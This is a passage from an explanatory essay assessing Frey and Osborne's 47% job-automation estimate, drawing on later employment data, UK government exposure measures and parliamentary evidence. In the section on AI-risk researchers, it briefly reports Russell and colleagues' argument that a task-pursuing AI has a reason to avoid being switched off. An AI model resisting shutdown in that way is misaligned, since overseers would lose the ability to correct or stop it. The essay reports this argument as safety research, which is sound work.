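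Their last argument was that when they hid some of the 70 labels, their model predicted the missing ones more accurately than the OECD's did. Like the test in the 2013 paper, this doesn't show that the labels are right. Wolters noted that the Oxford group had marked fashion designers as not automatable, although Amazon had already developed software that generated clothing designs. He also thought it odd that airline pilots scored 0.18 and industrial truck operators 0.93, when pilots of Airbus planes flew by hand for only three and a half minutes of an average flight. Because each label applies to a whole occupation, the test also can't show whether two people in the same occupation face the same risk.

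The two lower estimates start from the same labels as the 47% figure, so they aren't independent checks on it, but they show how far the number falls when researchers change their assumptions about what happens within an occupation. A government that quoted only one of the three figures left out most of the uncertainty.

### Britain's sorting by exposure and complementarity

British officials have since moved from estimating jobs "at risk" to measuring exposure, the extent to which AI could perform or affect a job's tasks, whether or not the job disappears. In 2023 the UK government's *Impact of AI on UK Jobs and Training* found professional occupations more exposed than others, especially in finance, law and business management. The White House had found nearly the reverse in 2016, when the best-paid occupations had the lowest automation risk scores. Accountants are an exception, since they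 also had a high score in the Oxford study.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) added a second measure, complementarity, to an exposure index. Both come from work by the International Monetary Fund. The exposure index compares what AI applications can do with the human abilities an occupation requires, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most. Complementarity depends on the setting of the work, including how much responsibility a worker has for other people and how serious a mistake would be. Where complementarity is high, AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them.

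| | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced economies (average) | 26% | 32% | 42% |

British workers are more exposed than the average for advanced economies, but the whole difference is in the group with high exposure and high complementarity. The share in the more worrying group, with high exposure and low complementarity, is 32% both in Britain and on average across advanced economies.

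This classification does not use Frey and Osborne's scores, but it has some of the same weaknesses. It rates whole occupations, so it misses differences between workers in the same occupation, and someone still has to decide what counts as "high". The officials wrote that researchers had not extensively validated such indices against real outcomes, and that a job's exposure does not show whether any employer has adopted AI. The Greater London Authority (2026) found London's workforce more exposed to generative AI than any other region's, but similarly warned that high exposure "does not automatically mean job losses". In a written answer that November (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026), the minister Andrew Western said the Chancellor had announced a further £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on employment and living standards.

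MPs had discussed the classification in July, as recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a transcript of oral evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. The Labour MP Justin Madders described how the government sorted jobs by exposure and complementarity. His "rough guess" was that jobs with high exposure and low complementarity were most at risk, as the government also holds, and he asked the witnesses, including Frey, whether the approach was right.

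None of them simply said yes. Martha Lane Fox, a member of the House of Lords, said she had "literally no idea" which jobs AI would augment most, and that policymakers should concentrate on giving everyone access and training. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who spoke about trade union members' experience of AI, wanted policies that would be worthwhile whatever happened, much as the White House had argued in 2016. When Madders asked about driverless cars, Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work raised the problem of how easily workers can change jobs, which neither exposure nor complementarity measures. She said that taxi drivers and administrative staff in finance are both very exposed, but that the office workers have clearer routes into other jobs.

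## Mass unemployment as an AI risk, and what happened to jobs

While officials were using Frey and Osborne's scores to argue for training, other people cited the paper in a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. That debate involves fears of both technological unemployment and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and they can't stop it. Either could happen without the other, since AI that stayed fully under human control could still put people out of work, and a system could become dangerous before it had taken anyone's job.

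### The paper's ties to AI-risk researchers

The 2013 paper is only about jobs, but some of the people around it were studying loss of control over AI. Oxford's engineering department and the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology hosted the "Machines and Employment" workshop, which produced the 70 hand labels. Frey and Osborne thank Bostrom for his suggestions, along with Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Daniel Dewey. The last four all worked on the risks of advanced technology, and Dewey held a research fellowship in machine superintelligence at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

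The same note includes thanks to economists such as Claudia Goldin and David Dorn. Academics routinely thank anyone who comments on a draft, so the list shows that the two groups were in contact, but not that Bostrom or his colleagues endorsed the 47% estimate. The estimate also didn't assume anything like superintelligence.

Osborne gave feedback on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which accompanied a 2015 open letter on AI signed by more than 8,000 people. The paper listed research that might keep AI useful and safe. It cited the Oxford paper among several works on inequality and unemployment, and again beside the question of when, and in what order, jobs would become automated, but it didn't quote the 47% estimate.

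The paper discusses jobs under short-term priorities and loss of control under long-term priorities. On jobs, Russell and colleagues suggested research on education, the safety net and basic income, and warned that "unemployment is not the same as leisure". On loss of control, they wrote that a system that chooses the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task once it is off.

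They argued that some safety research on this second problem is worth funding if AI has a non-negligible chance of surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, much as people insure a house that probably won't burn down. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate about jobs, so an error in the 47% figure wouldn't weaken it.

### The Commons inquiry of 2016

British MPs raised the two fears together. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) from 24 May opens with the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoting Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". In her next question she asked whether these technologies would replace people or remain tools. Later in the session the Labour MP Jim Dowd began with autonomous weapons, then asked about the public's fear of creating something "we may not be able to control".

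Osborne appeared before the Science and Technology Committee five weeks later, in June, and called general-purpose AI "a very distant prospect", according to the transcript. He agreed with a fairly optimistic witness from Deloitte that technology would create many new occupations, but worried about what they would pay. A truck driver displaced by a self-driving lorry might find service work at a much lower wage, because the social skills that machines lack are common among people and so don't earn much. He was therefore predicting more inequality, a much milder outcome than mass unemployment.

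He also explained that a machine can replace a worker without doing everything the worker does. Word processors couldn't make coffee or chat with colleagues, but they still replaced the typing pool. Similarly, he said, a self-driving vehicle that can't load bags might still replace its driver. He described jobs driving forklifts, mining vehicles and inter-city trucks as "imminently" under threat, which is hard to reconcile with his and Frey's claim two years later that their work had not addressed the pace of automation.

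The Conservative MP Tania Mathias then asked how anyone could verify that a learning system was still working as intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed with the label and said the question was critical for his field. He said he was a critic of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, partly because its results were hard to verify. When she asked about building AI aligned with human values, he said the difficulty was understanding what those values are. He took both fears seriously but never used the job estimates as evidence that AI might escape control.

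The estimate the panel heard was the British figure of 35%, from the Deloitte witness, Angus Knowles-Cutler. He told the MPs that it left out political resistance and the cost of the technology. The Oxford Martin School reported that the inquiry had also received Frey and Osborne's research as evidence on the workforce. The Future of Humanity Institute and three other organisations concerned with long-term risks sent a joint submission.

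The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, covers employment in one chapter and safety and control in another. The MPs quoted the 35% estimate and the Bank of England's figure of 15 million jobs. They applied Deloitte's period of 10 to 20 years to both, although the Bank's press notice had referred to several decades. They concluded that there was no consensus about how AI would affect employment.

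The Global Priorities Project, partly a Future of Humanity Institute venture, published one of the more reassuring passages on jobs. It argued that previously unimaginable jobs had replaced those lost in the industrial revolution, and that the same might happen again. So at least some of the people most worried about advanced AI were not predicting mass unemployment.

### Harari, Finland and basic income

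Writers who expected mass unemployment relied more directly on the Oxford study. Seven years after the paper, the New Statesman interviewed Frey and named the historian Yuval Noah Harari among writers who had used the study's methodology and called on policymakers to prepare for unprecedented unemployment. It also reported that Olli Kangas, one of the chief architects of Finland's basic income trial, had cited the study. The trial paid selected citizens a fixed monthly sum in 2017 and 2018.

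The argument for basic income is roughly that machines will be able to do nearly half of all jobs, so a large part of the population will lose its wages, and the state should therefore pay everyone an income that doesn't depend on work. The predicted loss of wages doesn't follow from the 47% estimate, which leaves out new jobs and the cost of replacing people. A trial like Finland's can't test that prediction or show what would happen if work ran out, because it studies how people behave when they get a guaranteed payment in a country where most adults still work.

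The case for basic income doesn't depend on the 47% figure. Its supporters also defend it on grounds of fairness, and one of the books Russell and his colleagues cited on its ethical foundations dates from 1992, two decades before the estimate.

Frey opposes a universal basic income. He told the New Statesman that replacing existing welfare systems with equal payments to everyone would make incomes less equal, presumably because money that now goes to poor people would also go to the better-off. He preferred a negative income tax, an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, which guarantees a minimum income through a payment that shrinks as people earn more. If the minimum is £10,000 and the state withdraws 50p for each pound earned, someone with no earnings gets £10,000, someone who earns £8,000 ends up with £14,000, and the payment stops at earnings of £20,000. Frey added that many people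 value work for its own sake, and that a payment can't replace this.

In the same interview, Frey defended the 2013 study as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", although he and Osborne had written two years earlier that it wasn't a prediction. He may have been using the word loosely, since he still distinguished between jobs at higher risk and jobs that employers will actually automate. But if the scores predict anything, later employment figures should show it.

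### The scores against later employment

Coelli and Borland ran the most careful test. They examined whether the scores helped explain the percentage change in US employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Because Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast total employment, Coelli and Borland tested only whether high-scoring occupations did worse than low-scoring ones.

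High-scoring occupations did do worse, but they still grew. Employment rose by about 7.4% in the occupations above the 0.7 cut-off and 10.9% in the others, and the gap was small enough to be chance. The full range of scores worked better. If $p$ is an occupation's score, the line that best fits the data is

$$\text{growth in per cent} \approx 13.0 - 6.6p$$

An occupation with a score of 0 would have grown by 13% and one with a score of 1 by 6.4%. This relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

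Coelli and Borland then added measures based on what economists already knew about computers and jobs. In one version they sorted occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive, and in another they used an index of how routine the tasks are. The last column below gives the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if the scores had no connection with growth.

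| Also in the model | Growth at score 1 compared with score 0 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 points lower | 0.006 |
| Routine and manual categories | 2.7 points lower | 0.345 |
| Routine-task index | 1.6 points lower | 0.704 |

With either measure in the model, the scores no longer added anything useful. The categories alone explained 8.2% of the variation, and adding the scores raised this only to 8.4%, because the scores largely repeat the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. About 81% of employment in routine cognitive work, such as clerical jobs, was in high-risk occupations, compared with 12% in non-routine cognitive work. Routine cognitive employment grew by only about 1% over the five years, while every other group grew by 11% or 12%.

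This is a serious problem for the paper, because Frey and Osborne justified their method by arguing that the routine-task framework was no longer adequate. The evidence supports their idea of bottlenecks slightly more than it supports their scores. Occupations that need the least perception and manipulation grew about six points less than those in the middle, as the theory implies, even though the model had given higher scores to jobs needing more dexterity. But occupations that need the most perception and manipulation showed no clear advantage.

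Five years is a short period, and demand can outweigh any effect of technology. For example, personal care aides had a high risk score, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million, probably because an ageing population needed more care.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank critical of warnings about job losses, published *Oops*, a commentary that tested the estimate over a longer period but less carefully. It found a modest correlation of 0.26 between the risk scores and job losses, where 1 would be a perfect match. The text calls the correlation negative, but its explanation makes clear that higher scores went with slightly worse employment. Squaring 0.26 shows that the scores explain about 7% of the variation in job losses.

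The commentary's most striking example is insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores. Their employment grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score, fell by 8.9%. Two occupations out of 702 prove little, but the underwriters are interesting because the Oxford group had labelled them as automatable by hand, so the mismatch between their score and their job growth can't be attributed to the classifier.

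ITIF also pointed out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and that unemployment was 3.7%. These figures are good evidence against predictions of mass unemployment within the decade, but weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne. ITIF wrongly said they had estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years.

Frey and Osborne can reply that an estimate of what machines could do, with no date attached, is compatible with any employment figures. For example, software may already be able to assess most insurance applications while insurers keep their underwriters. This defence is valid, but it removes most of the estimate's value as a guide to policy. A minister deciding how many retraining places to fund needs to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs and when. An estimate compatible with either no job losses in twenty years or 65 million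 can't help with that decision. The defence also doesn't apply to the paper's own remarks about timing.

### After generative AI

Once chatbots such as ChatGPT could write fluent text, Frey and Osborne revisited their argument in "Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal", published in the Brown Journal of World Affairs in January 2024. Frey (2023) had announced its conclusions the previous September in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*. Frey and Osborne found that the scope of automation had widened but that the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 still held. AI might replace people in many tasks they can do remotely, while long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person would remain human. Because the systems produced false statements, firms would mostly keep a person checking the output.

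The reappraisal changed which jobs were considered vulnerable. In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged the low-paid most at risk and predicted that truck driving would "soon" be automated. Ten years later they pointed to remote work, much of it in offices, as vulnerable, and Osborne gave driving as an example of work that generative AI was less likely to take over, because mistakes are so dangerous. He thought it would spread first in customer service and in warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings.

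Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI was suited to creative work that produced "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In a comment published by the University of Oxford, Frey and Osborne wrote that many jobs would be automated, but not by the latest generative AI unless there were major breakthroughs. They did not specify what would count as one. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the errors and lack of originality they described are evidence about the models of 2023 and shouldn't be taken as lasting limits.

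As of July 2026, Frey still saw little effect on employment. He told the Business and Trade Committee that "we are not seeing much" beyond a few areas such as translation and coding, where it is fairly easy to check the output. Elsewhere, he said, firms still need workers to verify what AI produces.

He expected larger effects to come, though not always through machines replacing people directly. If AI makes accounting easier, firms might hire accountants in Manila instead of the City of London. Heating engineers would get fewer call-outs if householders used AI to help them fix their own boilers. Outright automation would probably come later, in transport and logistics. He also repeated his earlier argument that employers redesign work to suit machines, so a job may not be safe just because some of its tasks are hard to automate.

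Another witness, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress, described effects already under way. He said that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant, partly because customers were using AI chatbots. In American cities where driverless taxis had spread, he said, some drivers had lost their jobs, but the bigger effect was that those still driving earned around 10% less. These examples come from a trade unionist and do not measure the whole economy, but the taxi case shows that technology can hurt an occupation even when most of its jobs survive, which a count of jobs at risk would miss.

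The most detailed figures come from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. They found no sign of widespread displacement.

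Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Firms mostly reduced hiring without dismissing more people, and the declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

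Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. That last result suggests that the change for young workers extends beyond the coding jobs Frey mentioned.

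The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year, so AI is unlikely to explain declines from earlier in the year. In a review, Brookings, a Washington think tank, described research on AI and the labour market as still in "the first inning".

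The Stanford economists measured exposure mainly with ratings of how much language models could help with particular tasks, and with records of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do. They did not use Frey and Osborne's scores.

The 47% doesn't support the best-known recent warning either. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. His figure can't be derived from the Oxford scores, though it is close to 47%, because they have no dates and treat a trainee and a senior manager in the same occupation alike. They also put lawyers among the safest workers and computer programmers below the high-risk cut-off. Amodei based his forecast on how quickly he expected AI to improve. The decline in young people's employment is better evidence for his concern than the 47%, but that shortfall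 was 19% over three and a half years, much less than the half he warned of.
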